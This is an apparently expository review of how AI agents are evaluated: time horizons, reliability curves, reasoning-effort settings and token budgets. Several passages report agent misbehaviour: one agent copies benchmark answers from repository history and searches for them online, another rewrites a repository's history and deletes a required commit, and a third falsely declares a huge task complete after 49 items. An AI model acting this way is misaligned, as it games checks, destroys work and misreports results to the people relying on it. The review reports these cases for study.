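METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the agent takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's test tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success.

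To estimate the horizon, METR runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time.

After enlarging its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Even the larger set gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

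The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between people. Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks, and METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when it switched to the larger set.

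Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

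An agent can be consistent on many individual tasks even near its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

### The half-life model

A horizon gives one point on the curve, and many users need a success rate well above 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. The Oxford researcher suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call the chance of failing at a given point, for a run that has survived so far, the hazard. If the hazard is constant, success declines like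 the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

```
P(success) = 2^(-t / h)
```

This is the independent-step model again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours. A 4-hour task is two half-lives long, so the agent would succeed 25% of the time. Its 80% horizon is the t for which 2^(-t/2) = 0.8, which is 2 × log2(1/0.8) = 0.64 hours, or about 39 minutes. Its 99% horizon is less than 2 minutes.

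Later models have had shorter 80% horizons than this rule predicts. For GPT-5, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that quotes METR's results, gives a measured figure of 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but the measured figure was a little over an hour.

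Part of that gap comes from how METR fits its curve. In a March review of its methods, METR (2026) noted that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve. When it counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which is much closer to the 2.9 hours that the half-life model would give.

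Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard directly by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

```
P(success) = 2^(-(t / h)^k)
```

With k = 1, this is the half-life model, and with k below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The analysis persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in February 2026. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the typical k for agents is about 0.6. For a 50% horizon of 2 hours, the three values of k give:

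| k | 80% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life model) | 39 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (agents) | 18 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 6 minutes | 31% |

GPT-5's two horizons correspond to a k of about 0.67, in line with Hamilton's estimates. Hamilton's data end with Claude Opus 4.5, so k may differ for newer models.

The choice of curve matters a lot at high reliability. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with METR's. The data hardly favor either curve, since Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 can't rely on any of these formulas and will have to test the agent on the company's own work.

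The data don't establish Hamilton's interpretation of the falling hazard, that agents "get better over time" during a task, because they record whether each run succeeded and not when it went wrong. A mixture of tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose an agent always solves half of all tasks, whatever their length, and has a half-life of one hour on the others. Its overall success rate would fall quickly at first and then level off near 50%, even though the agent never improves during a run. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third and never solved another third, which suggests that such a mixture explains at least part of the effect. The falling hazard is therefore compatible with self-conditioning, since agents could get worse during individual runs while the mixture of tasks flattens the overall curve.

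### Consistent and inconsistent failures

The same distinction between tasks an agent never solves and tasks it sometimes solves underlies *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which divides a model's error into two parts:

```
error = bias² + variance
```

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to switch between answers. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance's share of total error. Its motivation is AI safety. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show bias, whereas failures dominated by variance would look more like industrial accidents. The main finding is that error-incoherence grows as models reason for longer, even after the researchers control for task difficulty.

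For pass-or-fail tasks, a success can count as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Of the two imaginary agents from earlier that succeed 60% of the time, the one that always solves the same tasks has no variance, so its incoherence is 0. The one that solves any task with probability 0.6 has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, so its incoherence is 60%.

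By this measure, the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested were fairly coherent. The pass@5 and pass^5 figures for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym and Devstral-2 on nano-agent imply that variance made up less than a fifth of the error. Most of the agents' failures were on tasks they nearly always failed. But pass-or-fail scoring understates the inconsistency, since an agent that breaks a program in a different way on each run gets the same score every time.

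The share of error that comes from variance can rise because an agent has improved. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it 60% of the time goes from an incoherence of 0 to 60%, because its bias has shrunk. It is also hard to tell whether long reasoning causes inconsistency. Uncertainty may cause a model to reason for longer, and tasks that look equally difficult to the researchers may not be equally difficult for the model. Separating bias from variance is most useful for deciding how to respond to a failure. If an agent fails a task only sometimes, another attempt may be enough, provided someone can recognize the good result. If it fails every time, it probably needs better tools, clearer instructions or a stronger model.

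## How effort varies with task difficulty

Because the model usually determines when a run ends, one run of an agent may take five steps and another fifty. Agents use more computation on harder tasks, but the correlation is weak. Many models also have a setting that makes them reason more, which increases computation on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

### Spending on easy and hard tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the same harness throughout. Experts had already estimated how long each task would take a professional developer, so the researchers had a measure of difficulty that didn't depend on any model.

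The agents used more tokens on tasks with longer time estimates, but the two rankings agreed only modestly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.32 (1 means two rankings put every pair of tasks in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated). Of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task estimated to take over an hour. Of the tasks estimated to take over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task estimated to take under 15 minutes.

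Human time is a poor guide to an agent's workload, so some of this mismatch is weak evidence about the agents. Difficulty can also be measured by whether the models solve a task. All eight models solved 230 of the tasks, and all eight failed another 100. They generally used more tokens on the 100 they failed, but the increase ranged from under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The models also ranked in roughly the same order by token use on both sets of tasks. Much of the token use on a task therefore depends on which model is running.

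The extra tokens used on the 100 failed tasks produced no solutions. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognize a task they can't solve, so they keep exploring and retrying. An agent that gave up sooner would have saved money on these tasks, but it would presumably also have abandoned some tasks that it now solves late in the run.

When the same model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Cost varied most between runs on the most expensive tasks. Even exact knowledge of a task's difficulty would therefore give only a rough estimate of its cost.

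The researchers ranked each task's four runs by cost to see whether the more expensive runs were more accurate. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. The paper's introduction says that accuracy falls at the highest cost. A separate analysis based on output tokens shows this drop, but the analysis of total cost does not. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

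An agent keeps working when its first fix fails the tests, so the difficulties that make failure likely also make the run long. Comparing long runs with short ones therefore can't show that working longer harms an agent. Measuring the effect of effort requires changing the effort while keeping the task the same.

Bai and colleagues also asked each agent to predict its own token use before it started. The agent could explore the code and run the existing tests, but it had to report an estimate instead of fixing the bug. The predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model underestimated its use. Without the worked example in the prompt, the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21 for the two models that could still follow the instructions. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as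 much on estimating as on the task.

### Very simple tasks

Agents that judge difficulty badly might waste the most effort on trivial tasks. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) begins with an example in which an agent asked to replace an icon on a web page rereads much of the project before changing two lines. Yin and Feng propose that an agent first estimate what the task needs, then make the smallest plausible change, and look further only if a check fails.

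The main result, an 85% cut in cost, comes from a simulator, where the baseline is a hand-written policy that always reads every file. The figure shows how wasteful that policy would be, but it doesn't measure how often real agents follow it.

Yin and Feng found much less over-reading when they used a real model. GPT-4o made five changes to a ten-file open-source Python library, running each change three times under each of three prompts. Even when the prompt told it to read everything first, it opened only one to four files. The proposed method used 18% fewer tokens than that prompt and 4% fewer than a plain one. With 15 runs per prompt, the 4% difference is probably noise.

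GPT-4o also adjusted its token use to the task. With the plain prompt, it used about 4,500 tokens to change a version number and about 260,000 to rename a class that other files depended on. Yin and Feng calculated the minimum number of tokens for each change from the size of the files that the agent had to touch. The agent used about 21 times the minimum for the version number and 26 times the minimum for the class. The evidence is limited to five tasks and a model from 2024, but it doesn't support the idea that agents waste the most tokens, relative to what a task needs, on the simplest tasks.

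### The puzzle dispute

An earlier dispute concerned tasks that become too hard. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. The models had no tools and had to write out every move, which a simulator checked.

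Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their counterparts that answered without long reasoning, and found three ranges of difficulty:

- On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, reasoning helped.
- On large puzzles, both kinds of model scored close to zero.

The most discussed finding was that the reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then wrote less beyond about the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most of their 64,000-token allowance was still unused. The drop was sharpest for OpenAI's o3-mini and milder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning in these models had a fundamental scaling limit.

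Critics raised two objections. One was that the answers to the largest puzzles were longer than the output limit. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens. A model that cuts its reasoning short on such a puzzle may be responding sensibly to an impossible request. The other objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, so a model that failed to move them hadn't made a mistake.

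Both objections are sound for the largest puzzles, but they don't explain why the models failed on smaller ones. The models began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, which takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,600 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution.

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability, though, because the solution doubles in length with each added disk. Under the independent-step model from the previous section, a solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete 8 disks 77% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. This explains only part of the collapse, because Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves on 12 disks but after more than 100 moves on 10.

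The puzzles are mostly no longer relevant for agents, since an agent with a command line can write a short program that prints the moves. Whether an agent's effort drops when a task is too hard seems to depend on the model. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested generally spent more effort on the tasks they all failed. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, whose functions they had to discover by trying them. GPT-5.4 quit before its steps ran out in every episode it failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash never quit early, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2.5% of its failures.

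### The reasoning effort setting

Many providers let users choose how much a model reasons, on a scale that may run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "xhigh" (extra high) or "max". The same setting name can refer to different mechanisms. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models are trained to respond to a keyword in the prompt. For Qwen3, the serving software interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a limit. Kimi K3's training penalized runs that exceeded a token budget. None of these methods guarantees that a higher setting will do at least as well as a lower one on every task.

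*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compared the effort settings of eight models on four benchmarks. In two of them, the AIME 2026 mathematics problems and the GPQA Diamond science questions, the model answers each question in a single call. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, test agents. The table shows the percentage of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks that each of five models solved at different effort settings. The last column is xhigh for the GPT models and max for the others.

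| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

Each agent attempted each task once per setting, so the scores are uncertain by 6 to 11 points in either direction. GPT-5.6-luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, clearly benefits from more effort. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest, probably gains from low to high. The other three agents do not improve steadily in the table, and Inkling scored highest with its reasoning off. On AIME, which needs no tools, GPT-5.6-luna rose from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at xhigh, while GPT-5.6-sol had little room to improve because it already scored 96.7% at low.

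To separate cost from success, Sun and colleagues looked only at the tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. For these tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. Low effort was enough to solve them, so an agent that judged difficulty well would have spent about the same at any setting. The average number of model calls per run grew from 14.7 to 28.4, and because the harness resends the history with each call, the input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the model's cost by 2.5. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting works more like a fixed multiplier than like a budget that the model uses only as needed.

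These costs also exclude the user's time. Sun and colleagues priced waiting at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, which raised the cost of the $1.24 tasks to $4.62. That figure assumes the user sits idle while the agent works, so it is an upper estimate for anyone who does something else.

Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money, apparently because a little reasoning before an action avoids many later actions. On the tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning setting, it made an average of 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and "none" cost 4.6 times as much as "low". *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that Kimi K3 wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its messages and tool calls with reasoning off as it did at low effort, on both software tasks and a simulated shop.

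### More checking, and more looking up of answers

Higher effort also changes what agents do. Sun and colleagues had a language model label the steps in a sample of runs, and the largest change was in how much the agents checked their own work. Between Claude Sonnet 5's lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The extra checks did not change the result in either group.

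An agent can also check the wrong thing. GLM-5.2 passed a repository cleanup task at its lower effort setting. At max effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the benchmark's tests required.

On SWE-Bench Pro, much of the extra effort went into finding the official fix. The benchmark's original environments contained each project's full version history, which could include the later commit that fixed the bug. GPT-5.6-sol opened that commit in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at xhigh. In one task, the agent wrote its own fix, then found the official one, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched. A run with reasoning off solved the same task without looking up the official fix, at about a fifth of the cost.

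Sun and colleagues then removed the history, blocked most internet access and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of the 44 sampled tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved.

| Environment | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| Corrected | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

The model appeared to gain 16 points from extra effort in the original environment but gained nothing in the corrected one, although it still tried to look up the answer online in 68.2% of tasks at xhigh. DeepSeek V4 Flash still improved with effort, from 54.5% at low to 72.7% at max. These figures are rough because there are only 44 tasks, so each is worth 2.3 points. The benchmark also fails any run that costs more than $5, even if the fix works, which is most likely to lower scores at the highest effort settings.

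### Tasks lost at higher effort

Each of the eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest effort setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high. Too much thinking did not necessarily cause those eight failures.

Chance alone would produce losses like these. Suppose an agent solves a task 70% of the time at both effort settings. With one run at each, it will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and the extra effort will appear to have caused the failure. Two runs at the same setting would produce a success followed by a failure just as often.

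Sun and colleagues therefore turned to published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at each effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run passed at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks between high and xhigh and gained 7. Chance can also produce such changes, because a task that an agent solves a quarter of the time at either setting would count as lost in 22% of these comparisons.

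In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that losses, where higher effort fails on a task that lower effort solved, persist "at rates comparable to chance", and it declines to call them systematic decreases. It doesn't estimate how many losses chance would produce, so they could include a small real effect. Readers who see only the abstract, which says that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved", could easily miss this caveat. The results show that higher effort doesn't guarantee keeping every success that a lower-effort run would have had, but they don't show that the extra effort caused the failures.

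### Starting low and escalating

A user could save money by reserving high effort for the tasks that need it, but this requires identifying those tasks in advance. Sun and colleagues had the models read each task description and choose the lowest effort setting that would be enough. Their choices worked no better overall than settings assigned at random. Like the poor predictions of token use, this result suggests that models are poor at predicting a task's difficulty before they start.

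The alternative is to try low effort first and pay for a second attempt at the highest setting only if the first one fails a check. Let L be the average cost of a low-effort run, H the cost of a high-effort run, and p the chance that low effort succeeds:

```
cost of escalation = L + (1 − p) × H
```

If an agent tries each task at low effort and retries failures at high effort, the average cost per task is L + (1 − p) × H, where L and H are the average costs of a low-effort and a high-effort attempt and p is the share of tasks solved at low effort. This is less than H, the cost of always using high effort, whenever L is less than p × H. If low effort costs 30% as much as high effort and solves 60% of tasks, escalation costs 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 times as much as always using high effort. Real savings tend to be smaller, because the tasks that fail at low effort are often the expensive ones.

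On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6% of tasks with escalation and 83.0% with xhigh effort alone, and escalation cost 17% less. Escalation raised the success rates of all eight models but saved money for only four, and it raised the cost for DeepSeek V4 Flash by 88%. The higher success rates follow almost automatically from the method. Sun and colleagues calculated them from existing runs, counting a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had passed, so escalation could never score below high effort alone. Escalation also allowed two attempts per task instead of one.

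A fairer comparison gives every strategy a second attempt after a failure. Sun and colleagues calculated the results of this comparison from the DeepSWE runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task, with xhigh as the high setting.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
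| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Two high-effort attempts solve the most tasks, but escalating from low effort on the first attempt to high effort on the second costs less. For GPT-5.6-sol, switching from two low-effort attempts to escalation costs about $12 for each additional task solved. Switching from escalation to two high-effort attempts costs about $73 for each additional task solved.

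Escalation also depends on knowing when the first attempt has failed. These calculations used the benchmark's own grading to detect failure, which a real user doesn't have. In programming, a project's existing tests may be a fair substitute, but weak tests will pass some bad fixes and fail some good ones, sending the good ones back for an expensive second attempt. When an agent acts on the outside world, a failed first attempt can also change the situation the second one starts from, for example by booking the wrong flight.

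### Text an agent could do without

High spending on a task isn't necessarily wasteful. Zeng and colleagues tried to measure waste directly, which they define as text that someone could delete from a run without losing useful work. They had a language model read complete runs by agents built on six different models and mark four types:

- Restatement repeats information that is already in the context, as when an agent quotes a policy from its own instructions.
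- A duplicate fetch is a repeated tool call for information that hasn't changed, such as a second reading of the same file.
- Padding doesn't advance the task. An example is a long expression of sympathy to a customer.
- A detour is exploration that looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary.

About 18% of the agents' output was waste by this definition. Detours made up the largest share of that waste for almost every model. An agent can't avoid them just by writing more concisely, because it would have to know in advance which paths lead nowhere.

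To check that the marked text was removable, the researchers deleted some of it while an agent, Kimi K3, was working. Kimi K3's full reasoning is visible. At each step, a second model removed restatement and padding from the reasoning, and Kimi K3 then chose its action from what remained. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents work with many unfamiliar tools.

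| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 65.0 |
| Restatement and padding | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| All | 73.0 | 56.0 |

The middle row corresponds to deleting 41% of the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified and 46% on MCP-Atlas. Zeng and colleagues also deleted marked text from earlier steps and sampled the agent's next action 16 times with the text and 16 times without it. The agent's choice changed significantly in 3.0% of steps on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5% on MCP-Atlas. Their significance test would flag about 5% of steps even if deletion had no effect, so only the MCP-Atlas figure suggests a real change.

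The marking is sometimes wrong. When the researchers deleted the marked text from the first step of MCP-Atlas runs and let the agent continue, success fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks changed from solved to unsolved, and none changed the other way.

These experiments also deleted text only after the model had written the whole passage, including any conclusion that the restatement helped it reach. Never writing the restatement could have a different effect, because copying out a rule may make a model more likely to apply it in the next sentence, even if the copy isn't needed afterwards. The results therefore support trimming an agent's history more than telling it to think less. The savings would also be less than 18%, because input accounts for most of an agent's bill.

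### Longer thought or more steps

Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 at four effort settings and found that the effect of extra effort depended on the benchmark. On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the model took about the same number of turns and much the same actions, but reasoned for longer between them. On SWE-bench Verified, it took more turns. At max effort, it wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning per run as at low effort, and about two-thirds of that reasoning still counted as useful. Higher effort generally led to fewer detours and more restatement in the reasoning.

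The distinction matters when the harness limits the number of steps. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which reports from other agents conflict with the evidence on the screen. Most models had 20 steps per task, and a reference solution takes about ten. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of the tasks at low effort. At high effort it passed 3.0% and ran out of steps on 89.2%.

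Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to long thinking that crowds out actions and partly to the model repeating tool calls. The second explanation fits better, because the limit counts steps, not tokens, so thinking alone can't use it up. Other models didn't have this problem. Claude Opus 5 ran out of steps in 0.5% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1.2%, and both scored slightly better at high effort than at low. The collapse looks like a fault in one model, but it is a good reason to retest any step limit after changing the effort setting.

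More effort can also prolong a poor strategy. In ScrambleToolBench, the benchmark sometimes rotates the names of 7 of the 28 tools between tasks, so that each takes over another's name. An agent that has kept track of the tools can find a missing one by calling its old name, seeing which tool now responds, trying that tool's old name, and so on. This takes at most six extra calls, whereas trying names at random takes about 14 on average. Toh and colleagues found that agents generally didn't discover this method, even when they had worked out most of the tools. With more reasoning they completed more tasks, but by searching longer and at greater expense.

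An agent's effort might also depend on how the request describes the purpose of the work. If so, the agent could put different amounts of effort into two equally hard tasks.

### When more effort helps

Raising Kimi K3's effort setting from low to high increased its average success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Of the additional tokens, 69% went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same and 27% to tasks that changed from failure to success. Raising the setting from high to max brought no measurable improvement, and only 12% of the additional tokens went to tasks that failed at high effort and succeeded at max. Some of the tasks that changed to success would probably have succeeded on a second try at the lower setting, so these shares overstate how much the extra effort helped.

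More effort is most likely to help on tasks that a model sometimes solves, or would solve if it worked through more of the details. On tasks it always solves, more effort only adds cost. If the model fails because it lacks a tool or a piece of information, longer reasoning mostly makes the failure more expensive, unless it leads the agent to look in the right place. A high score at high effort can also mean that the agent found the answer somewhere instead of working it out, so it is worth reading a few runs before paying for that setting.

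Since neither the task description nor the model's own estimate reliably shows which kind of task it is, users have to find the right effort setting by experiment. They can run a sample of their own tasks several times at each setting and calculate the cost of each additional success. This cost varies widely between models. In the DeepSWE comparison, starting at high rather than low effort cost about $0.87 for each additional task solved by GPT-5.6-luna and about $127 for each one solved by Claude Sonnet 5.

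## What token and action budgets do to an agent

A token or action budget can stop a run, while the effort setting only influences how much an agent does. The effect of a budget depends on whether the agent knows about it and on what happens when the budget runs out.

### Silent limits, stated allowances and the context window

Many harnesses count tokens, steps or minutes without telling the model, which works as if it had no limit until the harness cuts it off. In *GateTruth* (2026), a test of agents on chip design, the harness compares usage with the budget only between model calls and after each tool finishes, so one long call can overshoot. At the next check, the harness halts the agent and grades the work as it stands. An airline agent halted this way might have cancelled a customer's old flight without booking the new one.

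A harness can instead state the allowance in the prompt and update the balance after every step. The model can then plan, for example by keeping one step in reserve to hand in its answer. It may also ignore the number. Ramp Labs, part of a finance-software company, put a live counter in the prompts of coding agents, with a warning that overspending would fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages, the agents never mentioned the budget. (They could have responded to it without mentioning it.)

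In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens per run and could check how many were left. Many ran out, and the harness stopped them. One agent instead stopped too early. It concluded that the workload had 49 items when it had millions, submitted 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

The context window limits only the tokens in a single call, so an agent can process millions of tokens in total without filling a 200,000-token window. It can also fill the window with most of its budget left. When the window is full, the harness has to shorten the history or end the run.

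### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context, and the harness resends the whole context every time. The first call processes 2,000 input tokens, the second 4,000, and so on. Over n turns:

```
input tokens = 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)
```

Fifty turns process 2.55 million input tokens and 100 turns process 10.1 million, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the input.

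Caching makes most of this input cheaper, because providers charge less for text that the server has already processed. *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. If every repeated token comes from the cache, and storing it costs nothing extra, the input costs:

| Turns | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
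|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | $12.75 | $1.73 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $50.50 | $5.95 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longer run by 88%, but doubling the number of turns still more than triples the bill.

Caching also makes token budgets hard to compare. In this example, a budget of 5 million input tokens lasts 70 turns if every token counts in full, but 214 turns if each cached token counts as a tenth of a token, as in *Agent in a Bottle*. Some budgets count only the tokens the model writes, so resending the history doesn't use any of the budget.

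### What a summary saves and loses

The other way to control the cost is to shorten the history. Suppose that after turn 50 the harness replaces the 100,000-token history with a 10,000-token summary. The model then processes 3.05 million input tokens over the remaining 50 turns and another 100,000 to make the summary, so the total for the run is 5.7 million instead of 10.1 million. The saving in money is smaller if the harness already uses caching. In that case, at the prices above, the run costs about $4 instead of $6, including the summary.

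A summary may leave out something the agent needs later. The airline customer described earlier wanted no insurance, and an agent whose summary omitted this might add it. *ContextRender* (2026) proposes measuring such losses directly by how often the complete earlier tool result is still in the context when the agent reuses information from it.

Whether summaries lower success seems to depend on how the harness makes them. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a plain web-search agent with SLIM, which periodically summarizes the run. Across three models and three sets of questions, SLIM scored lower in six comparisons, higher in two and the same in one. Most of the differences were small, but on one set Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.5% with SLIM and 20.5% as a plain agent. The paper's own method also uses summaries, and it beat the plain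 agent in every comparison.

Some harnesses store old messages and retrieve only the relevant ones. *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* (2026) found that retrieving three passages instead of ten cut the tokens used for answering by 68% and lowered the average score by 5.45 points. Retrieving twenty nearly doubled the tokens and raised the score by 2.39 points.

### A larger allowance that agents barely used

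In a November 2025 study, Liu and colleagues mainly examined whether search agents benefit from a larger budget. They gave agents a tool to search the web and another to open a page, with a separate limit on each. A run ended when the agent answered or reached either limit. The table shows averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

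| Limit per tool | Agent sees its balance | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | no | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. The agent usually stopped because it judged its answer good enough or was stuck, and it had no information about how much of the limit remained. Accuracy still rose by 2.1 points. A few long searches may explain part of the gain, but some of it may be chance, since repeated runs at the limit of 100 varied by about 1.2 points.

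The remedy, Budget Tracker, is a change to the prompt. At the start, the harness adds brief advice on how to use the tools when the budget is high, medium or low. After each tool result, it adds the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 100 calls, this raised accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the tracker with a limit of 10 matched the plain agent with a limit of 100 at 31% lower cost. Comparing the two at the same limit of 10 shows the tracker's effect more clearly. The agent with the tracker got more answers right but cost more, mainly because it opened almost twice as many pages. The study doesn't separate the effect of the counter from that of the advice. Since Ramp Labs' agents never mentioned a bare counter, the advice may account for much of the gain.

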